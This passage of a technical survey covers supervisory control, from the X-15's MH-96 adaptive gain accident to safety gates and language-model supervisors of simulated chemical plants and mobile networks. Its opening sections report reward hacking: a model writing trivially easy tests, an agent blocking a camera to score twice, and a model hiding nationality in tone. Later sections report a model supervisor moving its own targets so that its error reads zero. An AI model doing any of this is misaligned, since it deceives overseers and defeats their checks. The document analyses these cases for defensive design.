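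In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study recommenders that optimise long-term results, which have a direct incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. The researchers trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, and it predicted preferences well in simulated experiments. Designers can use these predictions to penalise changes outside a range they consider safe, such as the changes that would occur without the recommender, but somebody still has to choose that range.

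*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) examines learners that can influence how they will be scored later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for the tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. In another experiment, a simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. It learned to block the camera with a box and score twice.

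The MONA method trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The learner therefore gains nothing by acting now to raise its later rewards, and it behaved as intended in these experiments. The problem returned when approval was based on actual results instead of the overseer's prediction. In a loan task, one model had to summarise applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a second, frozen model made the decision. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. When they scored each summary by the decision that followed, the first model learned to convey nationality through tone.

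Both studies suggest that making the subordinate short-sighted isn't enough if its supervisor rewards outcomes. Krueger and colleagues' inner learners were short-sighted, but the loop above them kept whichever had the best results. A supervisor could instead approve actions for their expected effects, but then the subordinate won't learn good strategies that the supervisor doesn't understand. MONA also can't prevent a single bad action from earning a high reward.

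### How the MH-96 set its gain

The X-15's supervisor and the controller it adjusted were both conventional rather than learned. A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The aircraft climbed on its rocket engine, coasted above most of the atmosphere and glided back to land. In very thin air its tail surfaces had almost no effect, so it turned with small rocket jets called reaction controls. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the control gains. Only the third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's adaptive system, the MH-96.

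The system's inner loop compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate that the pilot wanted, and moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference. The supervisor, called the gain changer, set the strength of this response. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. The report calls the gain at this point "critical". Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the gain changer's input as

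y = |filtered control signal| − k

The filter passes only signals near the frequency at which instability should appear, about 0.5 cycles per second in their reconstruction. The constant k is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. This rule needed no table of gains and no measurement of speed or altitude. As the air thinned and the tail lost its effect, the gain rose to compensate.

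Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe two ways the rule could go wrong. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contain some signal near the filter's frequency. The gain changer could not distinguish this from an oscillation, so it cut the gain. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the real oscillation, so the gain rose until the loop became unstable.

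The MH-96 flew 65 times between December 1961 and November 1967, and it helped most during re-entry. Its high gain damped most of the aircraft's swings before the aircraft reached dense air, while aircraft with fixed gains were usually still swinging at that point. In other parts of the flight, pilots rated the two systems similarly. NASA also found that pilot commands and spurious inputs cut the gain at bad moments, and that the gain sometimes rose above its critical value.

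Engineers had found part of this problem on a ground simulator. The MH-96 turned on the reaction jets automatically when its gain was high, because a high gain normally meant thin air. A sharp movement of the stick could lower the gain enough to turn them off. The engineers added a filter to block large, slow signals and changed the switching rule so that brief dips in gain would not turn the jets off. But the gain changer needed small, fast signals to work, and electrical noise could still look like them.

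The changing gain also helped hide faults. The electronics had two channels, and if one failed, the gain of the other rose to make up for it. NASA counted two persistent failures that affected performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. It also counted eight component failures that only maintenance technicians found. The aircraft flew well in those eight cases, but a pilot might not have known that part of the backup had failed.

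The MH-96 also had problems unrelated to its gain changer. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reconstructs a 1962 flight in which Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down while an automatic mode acted to hold the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The aircraft skipped off the atmosphere and went far off its planned course.

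### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th and last flight. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the aircraft at 45,000 feet, and Adams fires the rocket engine |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment starts to arc, causing electrical noise for almost three minutes |
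| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:34 | He switches his main attitude instrument to a precision mode that pilots seldom use |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes too far, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 10:32:28 | He reports that he has lost the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control tells him that he has passed his peak altitude, about 261,000 feet |
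| 10:33:05 | He switches to the left-hand stick, which fires the reaction jets directly |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him that he is a little high but in "real good shape" |
| 10:33:39 | He reports that the controls seem "squirrelly" |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | After three turns, the aircraft comes out of the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at their top speed |
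| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Thompson and Welsh report that noise repeatedly pushed the gains below the critical level during these minutes and slowed their recovery. At lower altitude this would hardly have mattered, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the reaction jets came on automatically only when the average gain reached 90% of its maximum, and they went off at 60%, so they were off for most of the flight above the atmosphere. Adams had no indicator showing this. The aircraft also responded normally, because the tail surfaces still worked when the jets first went off, and the jets later happened to come back on just before each planned manoeuvre.

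When Adams took over with the left-hand stick, he apparently misread his attitude instrument and turned the aircraft further from its heading. The automatic jets would have resisted this turn if they had been on. At 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin. About ten seconds later, a safety circuit disconnected the yaw damper. The circuit was meant to detect a broken gyroscope, but it responded to any yaw rate above 20 degrees per second, so the spin triggered it. Meanwhile, the spin and Adams's efforts to stop it masked the signals that normally lowered the gains, so all the gains rose to their maximum.

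The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and dived into denser air with its pitch gain still at the maximum. The tail surfaces began to sweep through 20 degrees and back at 26 degrees per second, taking about one and a half seconds per cycle. They controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams no longer had effective control of either. The aircraft broke up after about eleven cycles. In three and a half minutes, the gain changer had made both of its possible errors, first cutting the gain in response to noise and then failing to reduce it during a real oscillation.

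### What caused the accident

Thompson and Welsh conclude that "the system functioned as designed" but that the design hadn't allowed for this combination of events. They don't blame adaptation alone, because faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final loss of control. But they don't excuse it, since an adaptive system was supposed to cope with practical problems like these.

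Dydek and colleagues put more of the blame on the adaptive gains. They simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two combined pitch and roll surfaces. The aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the MH-96's gains began to oscillate. A modern adaptive controller with a proof of stability completed the same simulated flight safely. They concluded that the MH-96's choice of gains was inadequate for such a large change in the aircraft.

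Their simulation shows that this fault could produce a similar crash, but not that it caused the real one. They had no recorded data from the flight, and they couldn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. Their model lists only the engine, the two tail surfaces and the rudder as control inputs, so it leaves out the reaction jets, which are central to Thompson and Welsh's account. The comparison also favours the new controller, because its design explicitly allows for a control surface losing effectiveness. When the same researchers returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they wrote more cautiously that the controller and the aircraft "might have" become unstable together.

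The final oscillation may also have had a cause largely unrelated to adaptation: the combination of structural filters in the loop and limits on the actuators' speed. The filters kept the MH-96 from exciting vibrations in the tail, but they also delayed the control signal, and enough delay can make an otherwise good gain unstable, as the previous section showed. According to NASA's 1971 report, this delay caused sustained oscillations during development, which the engineers contained partly by lowering the whole range of gains. An actuator at its speed limit adds further delay. At the frequency of the final oscillation, surfaces limited to 26 degrees per second could follow a smooth command only up to about 6 degrees in each direction.

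Adaptation contributed little to the breakup if the oscillation would have started even at the gain that a correctly working gain changer would have chosen. But the pitch gain was stuck at its maximum, which is evidence that adaptation did matter. Barshi and colleagues add that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to. Disengaging it would have removed the high-gain loop and its filters as well as the gain changer, so this doesn't show how much the gain changer contributed.

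There is a stronger case for blaming the supervisor for the spin. A fixed gain would not have dropped in response to the noise, so it could not have switched off the jets. But much of the fault lay in using the gain as a switch for the jets. With a separate switch that the noise couldn't affect, the same drop in gain would have mattered much less.

Barshi and colleagues examine earlier causes, among the people and equipment around the controller. Managers had not required environmental tests of the wingtip experiment, because they didn't consider it critical to the flight. Adams's main instrument had two modes, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the normal one. Ground control saw erratic data and heard his reports of warning lights, yet kept telling him that all was well. Barshi and colleagues think he would very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission at those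 first signs. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended a heading display for the control room and screening pilots for vertigo. But Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also traces the loss of control to interactions between failing systems and to oversights in display design.

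These explanations are partly compatible because they concern different stages of the flight. Together they make a good case that a supervisor can contribute to a disaster without breaking down. They don't show that adaptive gains were more dangerous than fixed ones. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only loss of a crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. However, the three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96. If the programme's one fatal accident had been equally likely on every flight, the chance of it happening on an MH-96 flight would have been about one in three.

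## Checking a proposed change before it takes effect

The MH-96 put each new gain into use without any independent test of how it would affect the aircraft at that moment. A gate between the supervisor and the subordinate controller provides such a test, and admits, blocks or alters each proposed change. Du and Chan want a gate on every output of a language-model supervisor. Gates differ mainly in how far they look ahead. Those that need the least computation compare a number with a limit, while those that need the most simulate hours of operation.

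### Ranges and step limits

The simplest checks are the permitted ranges, step limits and waiting times described earlier. A program can reject a value outside its range or clamp it to the nearest permitted value. Both methods take little computing, but the result doesn't depend on the state of the plant.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives an example of what such a check misses. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column, with a language model supervising eight conventional controllers. One fault they simulated was a leak in the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column. The model lowered the setpoint for the drum's level to a value that was still within its range. The level controller then drained the drum faster, and the plant shut down about 13 minutes after the leak began. Without the supervisor,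 it would have lasted about 36 minutes.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that a system can be within all its limits and still be unsafe, because no available action can keep it from breaking one later. Its example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 125 metres to stop.

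### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture uses this distinction to decide when to take control away. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the plant within its limits from that state onward. The module must switch while the state is still recoverable, so designers commonly shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the plant could move before the next check. The car covers about 4.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so a module that checked it ten times a second would have to start braking about 130 metres from the wall.

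Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the high-performance controller was a person. A student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A supervisor's trusted fallback is usually a tested set of default settings. The PID tuner that returned to its baseline gains when the accumulated error grew too large worked roughly this way, but it reacted to poor performance, whereas a Simplex module checks whether the fallback would still work. This check matters if a deviation can grow large enough to push the actuators to their limits, because the default gains may then be unable to bring the plant back under control.

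The main attraction of Simplex is that the safety proof covers only the trusted controller and the switch, so engineers can replace the complicated controller without repeating the proof. This is useful if the complicated controller is a language model that its provider updates every few months. But somebody has to verify the trusted controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

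The module also needs a rule for when to give control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable. Each switch changes the controller, so a module that switches back and forth too quickly can cause the instability described earlier.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command even when a small correction would be enough. A safety filter instead searches for the safe command closest to the proposed one.

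Suppose the heated room must never exceed 23 °C, and a filter lets the temperature rise by at most half the remaining distance to that limit in each five-minute step. The room is at 21 °C. The supervisor has chosen a setpoint of 22.25 °C and the unstable gain of 4,300 from the earlier example, so the controller computes a heating power of 5,375 watts, which would take the room to 22.6 °C. The filter allows a rise of only 1 °C, so it cuts the power to 4,100 watts and the room reaches 22 °C. The swings would soon carry the room past 23 °C without the filter, but with it they settle into a cycle between about 21.3 and 22.1 °C.

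This filter acts on the subordinate's command rather than the supervisor's settings, so it can protect the plant whichever setting is wrong, but it has to run at the speed of the inner loop. It also leaves the bad gain in place and can hide a fault, as the MH-96's rising gain did, unless somebody counts how often the filter intervenes.

The halving rule is a simple case of a barrier function, a formula that marks the edge of the safe region and limits how fast the plant may approach it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) compares barrier functions with two alternatives. Reachability analysis computes the whole safe region in advance. A predictive safety filter searches at each step for a backup plan that starts with the proposed command, without computing the region. If it finds a plan, it passes the command unchanged. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of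 constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the plan must stay within every limit and end in a region where a known controller can keep the plant safe. If a later search fails, the filter can follow the rest of the plan it already has.

For setpoints, the equivalent is a reference governor. It picks the value closest to the request that would keep the plant within its limits forever if nobody changed it again, as *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025) explains. One common version moves from the old setpoint v towards the requested setpoint r:

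v(new) = v(old) + κ·(r − v(old))

The governor applies a fraction κ, between 0 and 1, of the requested setpoint change, and makes κ as large as safety allows. In *A Reference Governor for Overshoot Mitigation of Tracking Control Systems* (2020), κ = 1 applies the whole change and κ = 0 keeps the old setpoint.

Suppose a room is at 20 °C with a limit of 23 °C, and its controller overshoots every change by 20%. A supervisor requests a setpoint of 22.8 °C. A range check would allow this, but the room would peak at almost 23.4 °C. The governor first raises the setpoint to 22.5 °C, so the room peaks at exactly 23 °C. Once the room has settled, the governor can safely add the remaining 0.3 °C. The guarantee depends on a good model of a loop that is already stable, so this kind of governor is better suited to a supervisor that changes setpoints than to one that changes gains.

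### Trying the change on a twin

A gate can also apply the proposed setting to a twin, a simulated copy of the plant, and check what happens. This works for any setting that engineers can simulate, such as a gain or a planning horizon. But the result covers only the simulated period and is only as accurate as the twin. If the twin left out the plant's measurement delay, the gate would admit the gain of 1.5 that made an earlier example unstable.

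Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, use a twin to check new gains. Roll-to-roll machines unwind a long strip of film, pass it over driven rollers for printing or coating, and wind it up again. The wrong tension wrinkles or damages the strip. In this framework, one language-model agent builds the twin from operating data, another chooses and tunes a controller on it, and a third adjusts the gains after seeing how the line responds. Each adjustment must pass three tests on the twin:

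1. The motor torques, and the speed at which they change, stay within limits.
2. A combined score for tracking error, overshoot and settling time improves.
3. The largest tension error stays below a tolerance even when the twin's physical parameters vary within a set range.

If an adjustment fails any test, the agent has to revise it. The third test is a sensible way to deal with an inaccurate twin. The second has a weakness, because the score is the length of a vector whose entries have different units. For the controller that the agents chose, the entries were an error of 0.38 newtons, an overshoot of 16.31% and a settling time of 1.62 seconds, which give a score of about 16.4. An adjustment that tripled the error but cut the overshoot to 16% would lower the score to 16.1 and pass. Scaling the three figures first would prevent this, but Li and colleagues don't mention doing so.

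The framework was tested on a simulated line with six spans of film. The digital twin was deliberately inaccurate, with a friction coefficient of 10 instead of the line's 15. When one span's target tension jumped from 20 to 44 newtons, two adjustments reduced the typical error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, which was 35.4% below the error of a model predictive controller (MPC). In a second test, the line sped up tenfold, and three adjustments reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons, which was 70.9% below the MPC's.

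The results show that tuning through an imperfect twin can work. They provide less evidence about the filter, because Li and colleagues report no run without it. The comparison with MPC also gives the framework an advantage, because the framework made several adjustments based on the line's response, while the paper describes no such adjustments to the MPC. The framework has not yet been tested on a physical line.

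### A language model over a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) meas

ures the supervisor and the gate separately on a simulated 40-stage distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids. The lighter liquid should make up 99% of the top product and 1% of the bottom product. An action that corrects one product also disturbs the other, so the two are hard to control separately.

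Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash receives the compositions, flows, feed conditions and accumulated error. It returns a target for each product and a reason, but never operates a valve. Simple rules reject impossible targets, such as a top product with less of the lighter liquid than the bottom one, and a rate limiter smooths each change before the MPC acts on it.

| Arm | Who sets the targets | What holds the column to them |
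|---|---|---|
| PID | Fixed by the operator | PID controllers |
| MPC | Fixed by the operator | MPC |
| Model | Language model | The same MPC |
| Gated model | Language model, through the gate | The same MPC |

The difference between the second and third arms is the effect of the supervisor, and the difference between the third and fourth is the effect of the gate. The PID arm shows that the MPC was a strong baseline, since under normal conditions the PID controllers' total error was almost seven times as large as the MPC's.

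Rosenthal compared the ungated model with MPC under 16 combinations of feed flow and feed composition, all different from normal. In one task, the column started away from its targets and had to reach them. The 95th-percentile error, which 95% of runs stay below, was 58.55 for the model and 162.08 for MPC. In the other task, the column started on target and had to stay there while the feed changed. MPC did better here, with an error of 0.38 compared with 3.90 for the model.

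Rosenthal attributes this to the MPC's linear model of the column, which is accurate only near one operating point. A supervisor can help far from that point by changing the targets along the way, but near it the MPC already works well and moving the targets mostly interferes. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test an MPC with a nonlinear model or a gain schedule, which might have removed the supervising model's advantage. About half of the supervising model's 800 runs in the first task also failed to finish, and if the percentile excludes those runs, it overstates how well the model performed.

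In a further 50 runs under normal conditions, Rosenthal had the model supervise the PID controllers instead of the MPC. Regulation was again poor, and the model made the PID controllers perform worse in all four disturbances. After a 20% rise in feed flow, for example, the median error was 1.02, compared with 0.33 for the same PID controllers with fixed targets.

### The drift and the gate

The fourth arm has a twin gate. For each proposal, the gate copies the column's state and simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets applied and the feed held at its current condition. It then checks nine constraints, which cover the purity of both products, the liquid levels at the top and bottom of the column, physically possible compositions and flows, and actuator limits. If the simulation breaks any of them, the gate blocks the proposal, keeps the last targets it accepted and logs the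 reason. If it has not yet accepted any targets, the run ends.

The gate mattered most for a failure Rosenthal calls the passive follower. At one operating point, a 20% rise in feed flow let too much of the lighter liquid into the bottom product. In six of ten ungated runs, the model reset the target to this disturbed composition. As the MPC worked towards that target, the composition drifted further, and the model reset the target again to match the new reading. In one run, the bottom product was heading for 69% lighter liquid instead of 1%. The cooling-pump supervisor that reset "normal" every week failed in the same way.

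With the gate, the 95th-percentile error at this operating point fell from 11.46 to 0.77, and the median fell from 6.40 to 0.49. At a second operating point, five of ten ungated runs drifted in the top product, and the gate cut the 95th-percentile error from 9.48 to 0.60. A second set of gated runs gave almost the same results.

However, the gate did not stop the drift from starting. An invented example shows why. Suppose the limit for the lighter liquid in the bottom product is 3%, and every five minutes the model proposes the current reading as the new target. Each reading is 0.3 percentage points higher than the last, so the targets are 1.3%, 1.6%, 1.9% and so on up to 2.8%. The gate admits all six because the column could hold any one of them for 30 minutes without breaking a constraint. It blocks the seventh, at 3.1%, and keeps the target at 2.8%. The simulation assumes that the latest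 target will stay in force, so it misses the danger from the targets the model will propose next.

By the time the gate intervenes, its fallback has drifted too. The gate limits the failure but doesn't reverse it. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked, gated or ungated, returned to within 0.1 percentage points of the specification during the simulated hour.

In the first evaluation, the gate sometimes blocked a recovery. The model proposed returning to the original specification, but jumping that far from the drifted state would have required an impossible negative flow, so the gate kept the drifted targets. This accounted for 7 of the 48 blocks at the two operating points, but none of the 47 when Rosenthal repeated the runs, so it isn't a regular result of the design. It does show a weakness of gates that can only accept or reject a change as a whole. A filter like the reference governor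 could have allowed part of the move and then the rest, provided that a smaller step was feasible.

An ambiguity in the prompt caused the drift. The prompt told the model to minimise the accumulated error, but did not say that error meant the distance from the operator's specification. A model that measures error from its own target can reduce it to zero by moving the target. Rosenthal added one instruction to clarify this and changed nothing else. The drift disappeared in all ten runs at each of the two operating points. At the first, the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.13, below the 0.49 that the gate achieved with the old prompt.

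Fixing the supervisor was therefore the better remedy once somebody knew what was wrong with it, but the gate had limited the damage without anyone knowing the cause. Rosenthal tested the new prompt only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although an earlier model had drifted in the same way. All the gated runs used the old prompt.

### What the gate blocked

In its main test, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590, about a third. In 318 of those cases, it replaced a target that differed from the specification with the specification. Another 221 blocks changed nothing, because the model had proposed the specification and the gate put the same targets back. The other 51 blocks ended the run.

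Most of the 590 blocks had little to do with the drift. One limit caused 534 of them. The upper safety limit for the top product was 99%, the same as its specification. After several kinds of disturbance, the MPC settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above its target. That broke the limit, so the gate blocked even a request to stay on specification.

At one operating point, the problem stopped the plant from running at all. In each of 50 runs, the model first proposed the specification as its targets. The simulated column passed the limit within six seconds, so the gate blocked the proposal. The gate had no earlier targets to fall back on, and the run ended before any disturbance arrived. Without the gate, the model had never drifted at this operating point. The remaining block that ended a run was caused by a real mistake by the model, which proposed looser targets of 98% and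 2% at the start of a run with no disturbance.

Rosenthal describes the 318 replacements as corrections of harmful proposals. Under normal conditions, they reduced the error or left it unchanged. After a 20% drop in feed flow, for example, the median error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. But at least 262 of the 318 involved the limit that the specification itself kept breaking, since other constraints accounted for only 56 of all the blocks. The gate also blocked 11 of the model's 12 proposals in each feed-drop run. It improved control in those runs by taking the supervisor out of the loop, which fixed targets would have done more simply.

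The obvious fix is to leave a gap between the specification and the limit. The largest overshoot measured was 0.063 percentage points, so a gap of 0.1 would have covered them all. Rosenthal recommends making this change before treating the first proposal more leniently or adding a fallback that can recover from drift, but tested none of the three. Two larger questions also remain open. All the comparisons with the gate come from the task of holding the column on target, where the model was a poor supervisor anyway, so the gate's effect on the task where the model helped is unknown. The twin was also an exact copy of the simulated column, so the gate was never tested against wrong predictions.

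### Comparing the gates

Vyas and Mercangöz compared several gates on the simulated acetone plant with the leaking drum. They used 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults. Without a supervisor, the plant shut down in 18 of them. All the supervisors had to stay within permitted ranges, and separate safety interlocks could always override them. The table shows the number of shutdowns with each additional check.

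| Language model | Ranges only | Second opinion from the same model | Twin | Rules | Rules and twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new alarms | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The rules require the supervisor to fill in a record for each action. They check that the record cites real measurements and names the hazard, and that the supervisor has the authority to act and has followed the operating procedure, but they don't predict anything. Another call to the same language model provides a second opinion on whether the action makes sense.

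Vyas and Mercangöz ran each case only once, so differences of one or two shutdowns mean little. The clearest result is that the rules cut shutdowns from 13 to 7 for Llama, the smallest model. This may be because filling in the record prompted Llama to act, rather than because the rules blocked bad actions. When a single pump failed, Llama did nothing under the range check alone, but with the rules it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. The second opinion was the least convincing check, and it twice coincided with more shutdowns. A model that misunderstands a fault may well misunderstand it again when it reviews its own proposal.

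Using the twin also took time, which the experiment didn't count because the simulated plant was paused while the supervisor decided. Decisions that used the twin took an average of two minutes with GPT-5 nano and more than five and a half minutes with Qwen. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column failed, the plant had about seven minutes before it shut down. On a real plant, a thorough check could approve the right action too late.

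### When every step passes and the sequence does harm

The drifting column is one example of a more general problem. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) found another on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Language models could change setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops or start approved procedures. Fixed checks limited the range, size and frequency of changes. For changes to setpoints and control loops, a twin then simulated six hours with the change and six without it. The gate blocked the change if it would cause an emergency shutdown, bring one forward by more than six minutes, or push the pressure or temperature too close to its limit.

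In one run, the composition of the feed varied, but the plant could have handled this without intervention. The model GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and made five changes in less than six hours, including a 25% cut in production. Each change passed the checks, but together they caused large swings in the plant's liquid levels. A vessel called the stripper ran nearly empty, which shut the plant down seven hours after the last change. A better simulator wouldn't have helped, because the twin already had the exact state of the plant and the disturbances to come.

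The plant shut down in only three of 156 supervised runs. All three shutdowns involved the liquid level in the stripper, for which the gate had no safety margin before the shutdown limit. Alhazmi's account of one of them is inconsistent, since one passage reports no rejected proposals and another reports two vetoes by the twin. In the study's main configuration, Claude Sonnet-5 with a high level of reasoning, the gate made no difference to whether the plant shut down, because the plant kept running in all 39 episodes, whether with the full gate, without the twin or without any checks.

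The two failures need different remedies. In Alhazmi's plant, the harm came after the simulation ended. A longer simulation would help, and so would requiring the plan to end in a safe state, as predictive safety filters do. A reference governor avoids the problem for setpoints because it only accepts a value that would be safe to hold forever. The governor can always keep the last accepted value, whatever the supervisor sends next, so no sequence of setpoints can break a limit as long as the model is right.

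In Rosenthal's column, even that guarantee would not have prevented the drift, because every early target was safe to hold. The targets were wrong because they had moved away from what the operator wanted. A gate can catch this only if it compares each proposal with the original specification as well as the safety limits. In the invented sequence above, a rule keeping the bottom product's target within half a percentage point of 1% would have blocked the second proposal, at 1.6%, without needing a twin. But the model outperformed MPC at reaching targets from a distance, and such a strict rule might remove that advantage if it came from moving the targets.

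A gate could also simulate the supervisor's future proposals along with the plant. This would require calling the language model at every simulated step, and the simulated proposals might differ from those the model later makes. Alhazmi suggests checking short sequences of actions and comparing the plant's response to earlier actions with the twin's predictions. If the two diverge, control would pass to a simple fallback or a human operator.

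Alhazmi also proposes blocking any change when the plant would stay within its limits and on target without one. This would have prevented the five changes that emptied the stripper and many others, since the models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where the right decision was to do nothing. The drawback is that the supervisor does less. In a small pilot with another model, a cautious version of this rule reduced the time the plant ran without handing control to an operator from 100% to 41%.

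## Several supervisors and several layers

A gate tests whether a change is safe for the plant, but it doesn't determine which change to apply when two supervisors propose conflicting ones. Large systems often have more than one supervisor. Two may tune the same controller, one may tune hundreds of controllers at once, or a slow supervisor may change the settings of a faster one. Mobile networks can contain all of these arrangements and provide much of the recent evidence.

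### Fast and slow applications in a mobile network

A radio access network consists of the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the rest of a mobile network. Each base station serves one or more areas called cells. An open radio access network (O-RAN) uses standard interfaces, so an operator can combine equipment from different vendors and add control applications, much as a phone user installs apps. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides these applications into three classes.

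| Class | Time scale | Typical job |
|---|---|---|
| rApp | Over 1 second | Set policies using data from the whole network and its history |
| xApp | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Change radio settings using recent measurements |
| dApp (still a research proposal) | Under 10 milliseconds | Control a base station from inside it or next to it |

The rApps pass policies down to the xApps, which send their decisions to the base stations. The base station's software is therefore the subordinate controller, an xApp is its supervisor, and an rApp supervises the xApp. These roles apply only approximately, because an xApp that sets the transmit power comes close to acting on the plant itself. The controller in either layer may be learned. *EvoRIC* (Bao, Lee and Quek, 2026) mentions a system in which a language model in the slow layer guides a reinforcement-learning controller in the fast one.

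These classes don't guarantee time-scale separation. An xApp that acts every 0.9 seconds and an rApp that acts every 1.1 seconds both fit the table, but the rApp would evaluate each policy after the xApp had made only one or two decisions under it.

### Energy saving against load balancing

*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes four common xApps, two of which can easily work against each other. The load-balancing xApp evens out traffic by adjusting when phones move from one cell to the next. The energy-saving xApp switches off cells with little traffic.

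Suppose two neighbouring cells have equal capacity. Cell A is 55% full, cell B is 15% full, and the energy-saving xApp switches off any cell below 20%. If the energy-saving xApp acts first, it switches off B, whose phones move to A. A is then 70% full, and the network saves the power of one cell. If the load-balancing xApp acts first, both cells end up 35% full and stay on. If both xApps act simultaneously on the same readings, the load-balancing xApp directs phones to B while the energy-saving xApp is shutting it down. Each xApp follows its own rule correctly in all three cases, and the result depends only on the timing.

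In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) call this kind of conflict indirect, because one application changes a setting that is known to affect another application's results. In a direct conflict, two applications make incompatible requests for the same setting. In an implicit conflict, a change has an effect that nobody had listed in advance.

Learning makes conflicts harder to predict. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, point out that independently developed applications acting on the same resources can keep changing the conditions each other faces, just as a learning supervisor and a learning subordinate do. Two xApps that worked without conflict last month may therefore conflict this month, even if nobody has installed anything new.

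### The server farm that used more energy

In an early data-centre demonstration, Heo, Henriksson and colleagues (2007, *Integrating Adaptive Components*) ran two energy-saving policies, both conventional feedback rules, on a farm of 17 servers under a standard test that imitates an online shop. One policy changed the speed of the processors, and the other switched whole machines on and off. Each saved energy alone, but together they increased energy use.

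Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues, in *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems*, explain how this happened. When customers were getting quick answers, the speed policy slowed the processors to save power. Slower processors are busier, so the answers took longer. The on/off policy responded by switching on another machine. That shortened the delay, so the speed policy slowed the processors again. The farm drifted towards many slow machines.

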